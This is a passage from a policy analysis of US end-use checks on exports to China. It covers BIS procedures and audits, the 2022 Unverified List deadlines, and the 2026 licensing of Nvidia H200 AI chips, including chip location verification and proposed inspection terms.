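To start a check, an export compliance specialist at BIS searched shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers. After BIS approved the check, an export control officer, a BIS official stationed abroad, arranged it with the host government, went to the site and wrote a report. The specialist then proposed a rating, and a supervisor closed the case. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which concerns controls on Russia and Belarus, describes this sequence.

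In China the officer needed MOFCOM's permission. This also let the ministry send its own staff along, as it had done in 1998. The majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee later disclosed other terms of the classified understanding. It allowed only one full-time US export control officer to make checks inside China. The officer had to request a visit within 180 days of shipment, whereas in other countries BIS could make checks for up to five years. China did not have to accept the request, and if it accepted, more than 100 days could pass before the visit.

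The 180-day limit is worded differently from the similar six-month limit of 1998. In 1998 the visit itself had to take place within six months of delivery, so a slow ministry could let the time run out. If the committee describes the later rule correctly, Commerce only had to send its request within the 180 days, so Chinese delay could postpone a visit without canceling it. Resale after the first half year remained hard to detect, as in 1998.

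US rules continued to tie the visits to Chinese paperwork. BIS's 2006 proposal would have required an end-user certificate for every licensed export to China worth more than $5,000. Exporters objected that they already waited a long time for certificates and that MOFCOM lacked the staff to issue more. The final rule of 2007 set the general threshold at $50,000, which kept the total near the existing 500 to 600 certificates a year. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still gives that figure. Computers kept separate thresholds. BIS said the rule would let it check more kinds of goods, such as chemicals with weapons uses. But if China insisted on a certificate before each visit, goods below the threshold and goods that needed no license remained hard to check.

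Between 2016 and 2021, American officers made an average of 55 checks a year in China, equal to less than 1.5 percent of the roughly 4,000 active US licenses there. That was only 13 more than Commerce had made in the year to January 2002, when its officials were complaining about Chinese obstruction. The House committee says two officers made the 2016 to 2021 checks, but it also says the understanding permitted only one full-time officer, and it doesn't explain the second.

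The committee's report quotes Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department official who worked on export controls, as calling the understanding "an invitation for diversion". The committee wanted Commerce to renegotiate it or restrict exports further, and thought a visit should ideally follow within 24 hours of the request. Few governments would agree to let a foreign official without police powers visit that quickly. But the committee was right that a three-month wait gives a company plenty of time to conceal a violation.

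### More than two years without a visit

The visits in China then stopped. Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement at Commerce, told the Senate Banking Committee that before October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed a check in over two years (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). By his account, the last visit took place no later than the autumn of 2020. If the average of 55 a year covers all six years from 2016 to 2021, officers must have made some 70 to 80 checks a year before the visits stopped.

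The pandemic is an obvious explanation for the complete stop in checks, which lasted more than two years, though it is less convincing as the only one. China had some of the strictest travel and quarantine rules in the world, and local authorities closed off whole cities, which would have made visits rare and unpredictable. But the Americans who made the checks worked at the embassy in Beijing and did not need to enter the country for each one, and Chinese factories continued to operate and receive American goods throughout the period. Former BIS officials also said that MOFCOM had long obstructed checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

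Commerce could respond by putting companies on the Unverified List, which by then had more serious consequences than in 2004. An exporter selling to a listed company could not use license exceptions. It had to get a written statement from the buyer before exporting goods that needed no license, and it had to report every shipment of physical goods electronically. In February 2022 BIS listed a group of Chinese companies. Until that autumn, a company could stay on the list indefinitely while its government refused a visit.

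### The sixty-day deadlines

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced broad controls on advanced chips for China. The same day, a BIS memorandum from Axelrod set deadlines for cases in which foreign governments prevented end-use checks. The memorandum applied to every country, but all 31 parties that BIS added to the Unverified List that day were in China.

The procedure has two stages of 60 days each. Suppose BIS asks on 1 March to see a laser at a company in Wuhan. If the Chinese government has not made the visit possible by 30 April, BIS can begin to put the company on the Unverified List. If the listing takes effect on 10 May and the visit has still not taken place by 9 July, BIS can begin the procedure for the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List on the day of the memorandum, the second stage started that day and ended on 6 December 2022.

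A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote whether to add a company to the Entity List, and it can remove one only by unanimous vote. Once a company is listed, its suppliers generally need a license to send it even ordinary American goods.

Under the 2022 policy, refusal of a check could lead to a license requirement where none had existed. This addressed a weakness that had existed since the dispute over HPCs began. Most of those computers had needed no license, so Washington had none to withhold, and the 60-day limit that Commerce used in 2002 put pressure only on buyers who needed another license.

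The policy also punished companies for what their government did. To allow this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the legal test for the Entity List. It explained in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) that a company could pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control", such as a host government that prevents a check. BIS reasoned that it could not rule out diversion at a site it could not see, whoever was to blame. The 31 new names on the Unverified List included universities, a geological institute and a maker of biological products, as well as the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). Because a body such as a chemistry laboratory has little influence over China's Ministry of Commerce, the threat would work only if enough companies together, or a few important ones, could persuade the ministry that refusing visits did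 too much harm.

A company might not know what it had to fix. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* that the policy did not say how BIS would tell companies whether they were on the Unverified List because of government obstruction or for another reason. BIS also lists companies that it cannot find at their declared address or that cannot produce the goods. Only government obstruction started the second 60-day period.

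The deadlines make it harder for Beijing to offer visits to banks instead of research institutes, as it could in 1998, because each refused visit can now lead to a separate listing. They are less effective when a company no longer expects to buy American goods or is doing something worth hiding, because China could refuse the visit and accept the listing. BIS could then block future exports to that company, but it would still not know what had happened to the goods already there.

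### Beijing lets the visitors in

China reacted by arranging visits. On 6 December, the day the first deadline expired, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said at a public event in Washington that "we are seeing better behavior". By the end of May 2023, BIS had completed over 90 end-use checks in China, about three a week. Kevin Kurland, Axelrod's deputy, said in written testimony that the total for the first year was over 130 (cited in Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*, 2024).

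The monthly rate fell during that year, from about 13 checks a month in the first seven months to roughly eight a month in the next five, possibly because BIS was first working through requests that had piled up since 2020. Caixin Global's *US Commerce Department Verifies More Chinese Trade Entities After Policy Shift* (2024) reported that in January 2024 Axelrod again gave the number as more than 130 since October 2022. He may have been repeating the one-year total, so the figure does not show that visits had stopped.

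BIS removed companies from the Unverified List once it had verified them. It removed nine Chinese companies and institutes on the day it announced the policy. In a later round, it removed 27 parties while adding dozens of Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. BIS also added YMTC to the Entity List before the end of 2022. That listing is a poor test of the new deadlines because the House committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, had been demanding it since 2021 and later accused YMTC of violating the controls on sales to the telecommunications company Huawei.

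BIS applied the same policy to Russia and, according to Kurland, moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The United States had already imposed strict controls on exports to Russia in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and had a policy of refusing license applications for the goods concerned. The Russian government therefore had little to gain by admitting American inspectors. China, by contrast, still bought large amounts of American technology, so the threat of losing that trade could still influence its government.

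As visits increased, Americans were losing other ways to learn about Chinese companies. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, a US firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees. The authorities also restricted foreign access to company registration databases. BIS specialists use open records to choose which buyers to visit, so the additional visits were not necessarily better targeted.

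### How much of the rise came from pressure

In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published the number of PSVs for China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. US fiscal years end on 30 September, so fiscal 2023 began a week before the new policy. The last column shows the number of exports per PSV.

| Fiscal year | PSVs | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports per PSV |
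|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 | 10,300 |

The number almost quadrupled in the first year of the policy, from 62 to 238. This increase is more interesting than the ratios in the last column, but it needs careful interpretation. The ratios are less alarming than they look because the exports include every kind of goods, most of which were of no interest to BIS.

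The figures count PSVs that BIS approved, whether or not an officer carried them out. They also combine the mainland with Hong Kong, which US export rules now treat as part of China. The table lists 84 PSVs for fiscal 2021, although according to Axelrod China allowed no checks that year. Some of the 84 were presumably in Hong Kong, where American officials had long been able to visit companies without asking Beijing. Others may have been requests that BIS approved and later closed as unverified because nobody could make the visit.

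Hong Kong probably also accounts for a good part of the rise. Kurland's total of over 130 checks covers almost the same twelve months as fiscal 2023 and includes pre-license checks. Even if all of those checks were PSVs from that year's list, they would leave about 100 of the list's 238 unaccounted for. BIS must have made these in Hong Kong, or after October 2023, or not at all. If most were in Hong Kong, BIS made more visits there in 2023 than it had approved for Hong Kong and the mainland together in any of the three previous years.

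The war in Ukraine is a likely reason. Worldwide, BIS completed over 1,100 end-use checks in 2022 and over 1,500 in 2023. Checks that mainly concerned diversion to Russia or Belarus, which were unrelated to pressure on Beijing, rose from 174 in fiscal 2022 to 502 in fiscal 2023. Traders have sent restricted goods to Russia through Hong Kong, so some of these checks may appear in both sets of figures.

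The better evidence that pressure worked is the change on the mainland from no visits in over two years to more than 90 in under eight months. The end of pandemic lockdowns could also explain this change, because China abandoned most of its lockdown measures in December 2022, the same month the first companies became eligible for the Entity List. Axelrod told the Senate that the policy had "led directly to improved cooperation". In September 2024, The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) instead dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns. These accounts can both be true, because China could not have arranged this many visits while cities were closed.

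Two details suggest that pressure mattered. Estevez reported better behavior before China lifted its national pandemic restrictions, so their removal cannot explain the improvement. Before any deadline existed, BIS had also verified the nine companies and institutes that it removed from the Unverified List on 7 October, seven of which had been listed only since February. BIS did not explain how it verified them. If its officers visited them, Axelrod's statement that China had allowed no checks for over two years needs qualifying. Either way, the Chinese side had cooperated over listed companies during the lockdowns, most likely because of the Unverified List. That would mean pressure was already working before BIS added the threat of the Entity List.

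Pressure thus probably brought the visits back sooner than the end of the pandemic alone would have, though the inspector general's table cannot show how much sooner. The fall to 174 in fiscal 2024 may have happened because BIS had fewer old requests to work through. Having only one full-time officer would also have limited the number of mainland visits, however willing MOFCOM was. The fall is not a clear sign that the threat was losing its effect, since Axelrod was still praising Chinese cooperation that September.

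### Checks that BIS left undone

The inspector general was more concerned with BIS's behavior than with China's. Of the 642 PSVs in the table, 99 were still open in BIS's records when the auditors examined them, and BIS had never carried out 23 of those. The goods in the 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million in total. BIS had their descriptions removed from the public version, but they included items of concern because they might go to military users or be used in weapons of mass destruction.

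The auditors blamed poor supervision at BIS and did not report that China had refused any of the 23 visits. They recommended, among other things, that supervisors verify that specialists tell the export control officers to make the visits. A missed request is hard to correct on the mainland, because the understanding does not let BIS request a visit more than 180 days after shipment.

In most of the other 76 cases an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had yet to rate the result and send it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allowed ten days for a favorable result and five for a bad one. Half of the 76 cases had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. Some of the neglected results were bad, but in 13 cases BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its internal watch list, and in five it had not opened a preliminary investigation. Those companies could have kept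 buying American goods without the extra scrutiny a failed check is supposed to bring.

The companion audit on Russia and Belarus found that BIS chose its targets in a similarly disorganized way. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets. One looked at shipments 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. When auditors asked about their methods, most did not mention the bureau's guidelines for choosing high-risk shipments, and one did not know them. A specialist who searched for year-old shipments to mainland China would have chosen sites that BIS could no longer ask to visit.

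These failures were smaller than the Chinese obstruction. The 23 missed PSVs were less than 4 percent of the total, while China had shut out American inspectors for over two years. But Washington had full power to prevent the failures, and they continued in years when Beijing was cooperating. GAO had reported in 2004 that unfavorable checks had few consequences, and twenty years later BIS still did not reliably act on what its officers found.

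Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations in May 2026 but rejected the finding that the bureau had not done enough to enforce controls on China. He said end-use checks were only one part of enforcement and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. BIS managers did not know about the overdue cases until the auditors told them. The bureau's case system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each record to see whether a check is late. BIS told the auditors it would not add reminders because it plans to overhaul its computer systems.

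## AI chips in China: what can be checked, and what the computer record suggests

In January 2026, five months before the inspector general published those findings, BIS began to consider sales to China of the H200, a processor from the American company Nvidia. Such sales could give BIS officers far more to check. Data centers use thousands of these chips to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

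### What China may buy

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, until then barred from China, to "approved customers in China" if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on 15 January. BIS previously presumed it would deny such licenses, but now decides case by case. The rule covers chips below two limits, one for memory speed and one for total processing performance. The second measure combines operations per second with the length of the numbers processed, much as MTOPS did for whole computers. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips do not.

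An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and that China and Macau will receive at most half as much of the product as customers in the United States. It must also certify that the chips are not for military use and describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS also requires a list of the intended remote customers from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. The buyer may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users the license does not cover.

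Nvidia's H200 chips come from a factory in Taiwan and travel through the United States, where an independent American laboratory must confirm their specifications before export and may do so by testing a sample from each batch. The rule does not require anyone to visit the chips' destination. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it would routinely confirm exporters' statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a visit, and individual licenses may contain terms that BIS has not published. BIS has not publicly reported an on-site check of any H200 in China.

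### From approval to delivery

On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released license records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the total approved as "more than 879,000". The exact number was 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Chips approved, chips waiting and chips delivered are very different numbers:

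| Stage | Number of chips | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell | 3.4 million | Records released in November 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | The months before November 2026 |

The committee's figure is accurate as a count of approvals for Nvidia and AMD together, but not of deliveries, since the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which together make up 31 percent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained that companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies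 had received over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China". His percentage matches the approvals, but most of those chips had not arrived.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August the first H200s went to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and to Tencent under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case, but most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

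The Hong Kong stockpile is less certain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the figure of 600,000 chips to two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that covered all 600,000, each chip would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server had sold in China for about two million yuan, or roughly $35,000 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or the estimate is too high.

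Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this kind to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Approved companies with empty offices

The New York Times reported in November that Maginfra and New Matrix, two companies named in the records, had empty offices and connections to companies under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes both as buyers. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), however, Commerce cleared New Matrix to assemble servers with H200 chips, which would make it an intermediary. Times of AI names Wise Road, a blacklisted company, as the connection.

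Mast called the two companies fake and suspected they were fronts for smuggling. But he left open whether BIS had approved sales to them, and his committee's release mentions only Nvidia's requests to use possible fronts. The Times's finding goes further than the release on this point. Neither company answered questions from CNBC.

A company that assembles servers could do so elsewhere, so an empty office does not prove smuggling, but it shows how little the paperwork had established. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, Inquisitr reports. Pre-license checks could have shown whether the companies occupied their declared addresses, and Beijing had sometimes permitted such checks even before 1998. If American officials skipped them here, the gap was in Washington's procedures. If they asked and China refused, BIS had a reason to withhold the license.

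### Ways to find out where a chip is

At an approved data center, an official could ask to see particular servers and compare their serial numbers with the export records. The 2004 understanding makes such a visit possible but leaves the decision to MOFCOM. It also gives BIS only 180 days after shipment to request a mainland visit. If that period starts when the chips leave the United States, much of it could pass while they sit in a Hong Kong warehouse. However, American officials have long been able to check goods in Hong Kong without asking Beijing, so they could count the stockpile there before it moved.

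A supervised video call would save the official a trip. The official names a server, an employee carries a camera to it, and the official asks for close views of the label and the surrounding racks. This takes staff time on both sides but little else. However, the employee controls what the camera shows. A company could copy labels or film in another building, so the official would also need electronic identification from the chip. A video check would still need Chinese consent, because MOFCOM has claimed authority since 2007 over foreign export-control investigations of Chinese organizations.

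Most of the current argument concerns signals from the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay shows how far away it can be. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip to a chip 100 kilometers away takes at least one millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is no more than about 200 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds.

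Timing a chip's reply gives only an upper limit on its distance, because a slow reply might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The method is well suited to the main smuggling problem, in which a company in Southeast Asia buys chips and sends them on to China. It is much less useful for chips that the US has allowed into China, because a move from Tencent's data center to a military institute in the same city would change the delay by only a fraction of a millisecond.

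A missing reply is harder to interpret than a late one. A chip might not reply because it is in a closed military network, broken, in storage, or among the 600,000 supposedly waiting in Hong Kong. The Chinese government could also block the signals at its borders. American officials would then need to visit the chips that didn't reply or have other evidence about them, so the signals would help them choose sites, but they would still need access.

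Location verification requires spending on trusted servers and secure software, and it loses sales to customers who do not want a chip that reports its position. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats it as a key proposal against large-scale smuggling and assesses whether it would be worth the cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

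### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and would let Commerce choose the mechanism. The options include periodic on-site audits at the buyer's approved location, signals from the chip, and a statement from the company, so the act could take effect without any American visits to China. A company statement would add little to the assurances that Commerce already collects.

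Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, compares this unfavorably with nuclear inspections. The objection is sound for equipment that should not be there, but weaker for missing chips. To hide the sale of a thousand H200s, a company would have to borrow or recover a thousand chips with the right identities, which is difficult if the chips have to prove their identity electronically.

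In early December 2026 the act was not yet law. Lawmakers were considering it and two other chip security bills for the annual defense authorization act. Congress had used the same kind of law to require PSVs of computers in 1997. Support was growing among Republicans as well as Democrats, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

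### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has been more willing to discuss tracking in private than its industry association has been in public. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, said company representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* reported that in December the company was preparing to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. If that is right, the remaining dispute is more about who must accept tracking than whether it can work.

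Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the company had not knowingly diverted its products or broken export rules. The senators also asked about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, but it had found no proof. Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

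In 1997 Reinsch assured senators that computer manufacturers knew where their machines were because customers needed service and parts. The Megaspeed case is a reason not to rely on such contacts. Megaspeed was outside China and its contracts with Nvidia were worth $13.3 billion, according to Radar Digital, so Nvidia had ample opportunity to insist on inspection. But Nvidia also had a large commercial interest in continuing to sell.

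### Beijing's objections

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions in exported chips and told Nvidia to explain the risks. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer wrote that the chips also had no "kill switches" to disable them remotely, and should never have any.

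A function that reports location is not in itself a backdoor, because the chip can sign a random number without revealing what it is computing. But the buyer would have to trust software that an American company writes and can update under American law, and Chinese officials cannot easily confirm that the software does nothing else. They would have to rely on a rival's word about equipment they cannot fully examine, as American officials have since the 1980s.

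Beijing also has an industrial motive. It does not want Chinese companies to depend on American technology, so it has withheld approval for large imports of the H200. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek that they could obtain limited numbers to train models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, and the officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running models, according to a report in The Information that AsiaOne relays. A security scare about American chips would serve this policy whether or not the regulator believed in the backdoors. The two motives are hard to separate, and both make Beijing less likely to accept tracking as a condition of more imports.

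### The chips compared with the computers

The table sets the HPCs of the late 1990s beside the AI chips of 2026.

| | HPCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 exported to China in the first year of the 1997 law | 879,868 approved in about six months |
| Ease of moving | The buyer moves a whole computer | The buyer moves a server or takes out its chips |
| Remote use | Possible over a network | A normal business for data centers |
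| Chinese substitutes | Few machines, built with Western processors | Chinese chips with a large market share but weaker than the H200 |
| US leverage | Most sales needed no license | Every H200 needs a license, but Beijing limits imports |
| What officials can confirm without a visit | Sales and service records | The same records, tested specifications and, with tracking, a rough location |

Inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit than chips to check. Eight H200s usually share a server, so the 879,868 approved chips would fill about 110,000 servers, and a large buyer keeps thousands of servers on one site. Washington had approved only ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by May 2026. One post-shipment verification (PSV) can cover a whole shipment, so inspectors would not have to check the chips one at a time. Doing so would take more than 5,000 years at the rate of fiscal 2024, when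 the US Bureau of Industry and Security approved only 174 PSVs for all kinds of goods in China and Hong Kong.

If a buyer has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers and 13 of the servers have been secretly removed, an official who checks 260 servers at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. At a minute per server, that takes less than four and a half hours. If a tenth of the servers are gone, 29 random checks give the same chance. An official who checked only 38 neighboring servers would see about 300 chips but could easily miss the missing servers. BIS could therefore monitor a few dozen large sites with the staff for a few dozen visits, provided that it chose which servers to check and the company could not substitute others.

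The calculation becomes less favorable if the chips spread through many small buyers and intermediaries. It also leaves out chips that never needed a license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with export limits, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. These cards outnumber the approved AI chips by more than three to one. If the companies can buy them without a license, BIS will have many machines to follow and no license to withhold when a visit fails, as it did with HPCs below 7,000 MTOPS.

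Remote use is a bigger change since the 1990s than the number of chips. In the 1990s someone at a weapons institute might have reached a civilian server over a network, but the main fear was that the Chinese army would acquire the machine. A Chinese AI company can now rent thousands of chips in another country without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against leases of Nvidia computing power in third countries to Chinese companies. To enforce it, officials will need to know who the customers are, because a signal proving that a chip is in Malaysia does not show whether the customer is in Shanghai.

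A visitor to an approved site in China could not see whether an employee had sent a copy of a model's weights to an unapproved user. The January rule forbids this, but the weights, which are the valuable product, are a computer file that can be sent elsewhere without moving any chips. The older warning that a visit establishes where a computer is better than how it is used therefore applies more strongly to AI chips.

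### Will Beijing block inspection?

The House Select Committee thought in 1999 that China's conditions made the visits useless, and Steve Coonen, the former Pentagon official, later took a similar view of the 2004 understanding. Neither was writing about H200s, but their judgment, if applied to those chips, implies that Washington should not sell them to China on the assumption that it will be able to check on them.

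China has resisted US checks on exported computers over four decades. It refused visits after delivery until 1998, allowed a check of only one of the 191 computers in the following year's count, and shut American officials out again for more than two years before October 2022. Its reaction to chip tracking is perhaps more telling. China had earlier objected to foreign officials on its soil, but it also treated tracking as a threat, even though a signal from a chip brings no official into the country. This suggests that it objects to American knowledge of its computing as well as to the presence of Americans.

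"Block" is also inaccurate because China allowed about a hundred checks by the autumn of 2000 and more than 90 in the eight months after the policy change of 2022. Commerce was partly at fault in 1998 because it had not required the certificates that China wanted. Throughout, Beijing kept control over the place and time of each visit. For AI chips, it is reasonable to expect that Beijing would show American officials some of Tencent's servers after a long wait, but resist any request that let them choose the building and return later.

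On-site checks would be more useful for AI chips than they were for high-performance computers. Many of the suspect sites in the 1990s belonged to the buyers, such as research institutes and telephone companies, and China could keep inspectors out. If all the approved chips are supposed to be at known data centers, an inspector can detect a diversion by finding chips missing there, without seeing where they went. To prevent this, China would have to keep inspectors out of the approved site, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could count that as a refusal.

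### Can Washington buy or compel access?

Kenneth Juster in 2003 and Matthew Axelrod in 2022 both used pressure to gain access to Chinese sites. Other events helped each time, but access improved soon after Washington attached consequences to refusal. China allowed no visits after delivery during the long period when refusal had almost no consequences. This is the best evidence that a government that objects to inspection on principle will still negotiate over it.

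The strongest objection to using export licenses to obtain on-site checks is that this works only if China wants the goods more than it dislikes the checks. Beijing is now keeping out most of the H200s that Washington has approved, so H200 licenses give BIS little leverage. An American threat to withhold the chips might please the officials who want buyers to use Chinese chips.

Chinese AI companies see the matter differently because they want the chips badly. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server was selling for more than six million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. A license that required on-site checks would give these companies a reason to lobby MOFCOM to allow the checks, as the 2022 policy intended. They have even more at stake in their orders for $35 billion worth of weaker cards. A company could lose its share of those cards too if it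 were put on the Entity List because China had blocked a check.

It is unclear whether Beijing would believe such a threat. The Pentagon already lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as alleged Chinese military companies, and all four received approvals for AI chips, though some joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Customers in China and Hong Kong provide about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Acting on a threat against Tencent would therefore also hurt an American company, which was not true of most of the universities and laser firms on the Unverified List. The United States can still make the threat, but it has not tried it on buyers this important, and it approved hundreds of thousands of chips without publicly requiring a visit in return.

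### Are the cases too different to compare?

Some arguments made by the officials involved could support the view that the HPC record is irrelevant to AI chips, though none of them has argued this in detail. Reinsch insisted in 1997 that controls had to reflect what computers could do and who else sold them. Kessler made a similar argument in January 2026, when he defended the H200 rule in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology", he said, adding that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

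Several differences support treating the H200 separately from HPCs, and the old completion rate is of very little use for predicting the number of H200 visits. No HPC could prove its identity to a remote server. Chinese industry now makes substitutes in quantity, and Beijing has its own reasons for keeping American chips out. Every H200 sale needs a license, while most HPC sales needed none. The H200 has only ten approved buyers, all large, whereas HPC buyers included hundreds of banks, offices and institutes.

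The 1998 checks failed because US officials lacked access, which still depends on MOFCOM whether the goods are servers or chips. Signals from the chips would reduce the number of visits needed, but Beijing can forbid the chips, block the signals or refuse to explain why a chip is not sending any. The record of the computer checks helps show how an access agreement can go wrong, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many AI chips will be diverted.

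### Terms that could work

A workable arrangement would have to settle access before the chips leave American control. In 1998, Washington asked to inspect the computers only after it had let them be exported. A license for H200s could instead require the buyer to admit inspectors, and MOFCOM could consent to visits at the listed data centers when it issued the end-user certificate. BIS would not allow shipment until it had that certificate. This would also prevent a repeat of the 82 computers that nobody could check because their exporters had never obtained end-user certificates.

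The shipments should come in batches. If a company has permission to buy 100,000 chips, it might receive 10,000 and get the next 10,000 only after a satisfactory check of the earlier ones. Commerce did something similar in 2002 when it made a buyer's next license depend on a visit to its last shipment. A buyer that refused a check would immediately lose access to the next batch, without Washington having to start a long listing procedure. This gives no leverage over the final batch, so BIS would still need the threat of a listing after that.

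American officials would have to choose the servers, preferably at random, from a complete list of serial numbers. The laboratory that tests the chips in the United States could record every chip, although the present rule lets it examine only a sample. Under the 1998 arrangement, China could decide which sites to open. In the new checks, it could keep the right to accompany the visitors and to postpone a visit for a few days, but a refusal or a long delay would count as a failed check. A short delay is acceptable because it is hard to replace several hundred missing chips with the correct ones in a few days.

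The period for visits should start when the chips reach the mainland data center and last as long as the chips remain useful. Otherwise a company could wait for the period to end and then resell them. The agreement would also need a procedure for chips that break or move to another site, so that an honest company can explain a gap in the list.

China would want something in return, and a larger supply of H200s may not be enough. The most plausible offer is a narrow inspection in which officials would confirm the number and identity of the chips without examining the programs on them. Chinese engineers could also test the location software to check that it cannot copy data or shut the chip down, though Nvidia might resist showing them its code. Beijing could also ask for its technicians to attend the tests in the American laboratory, which would make the access less one-sided than in 1998.

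Both governments would also need to give up the secrecy of 1998 and 2004 and publish how many visits the United States had requested, how many China had allowed and how long each had taken. These figures would not reveal which company BIS suspected, but they would show within a year whether the terms were working, before the next several hundred thousand chips had shipped.

Even with all these terms, inspectors would know only where the approved chips were. They could not rule out that a military customer was renting the chips remotely or had received a model trained on them. If such use is the main danger, Washington would have to decide whether knowing a chip's location is enough to justify selling it.
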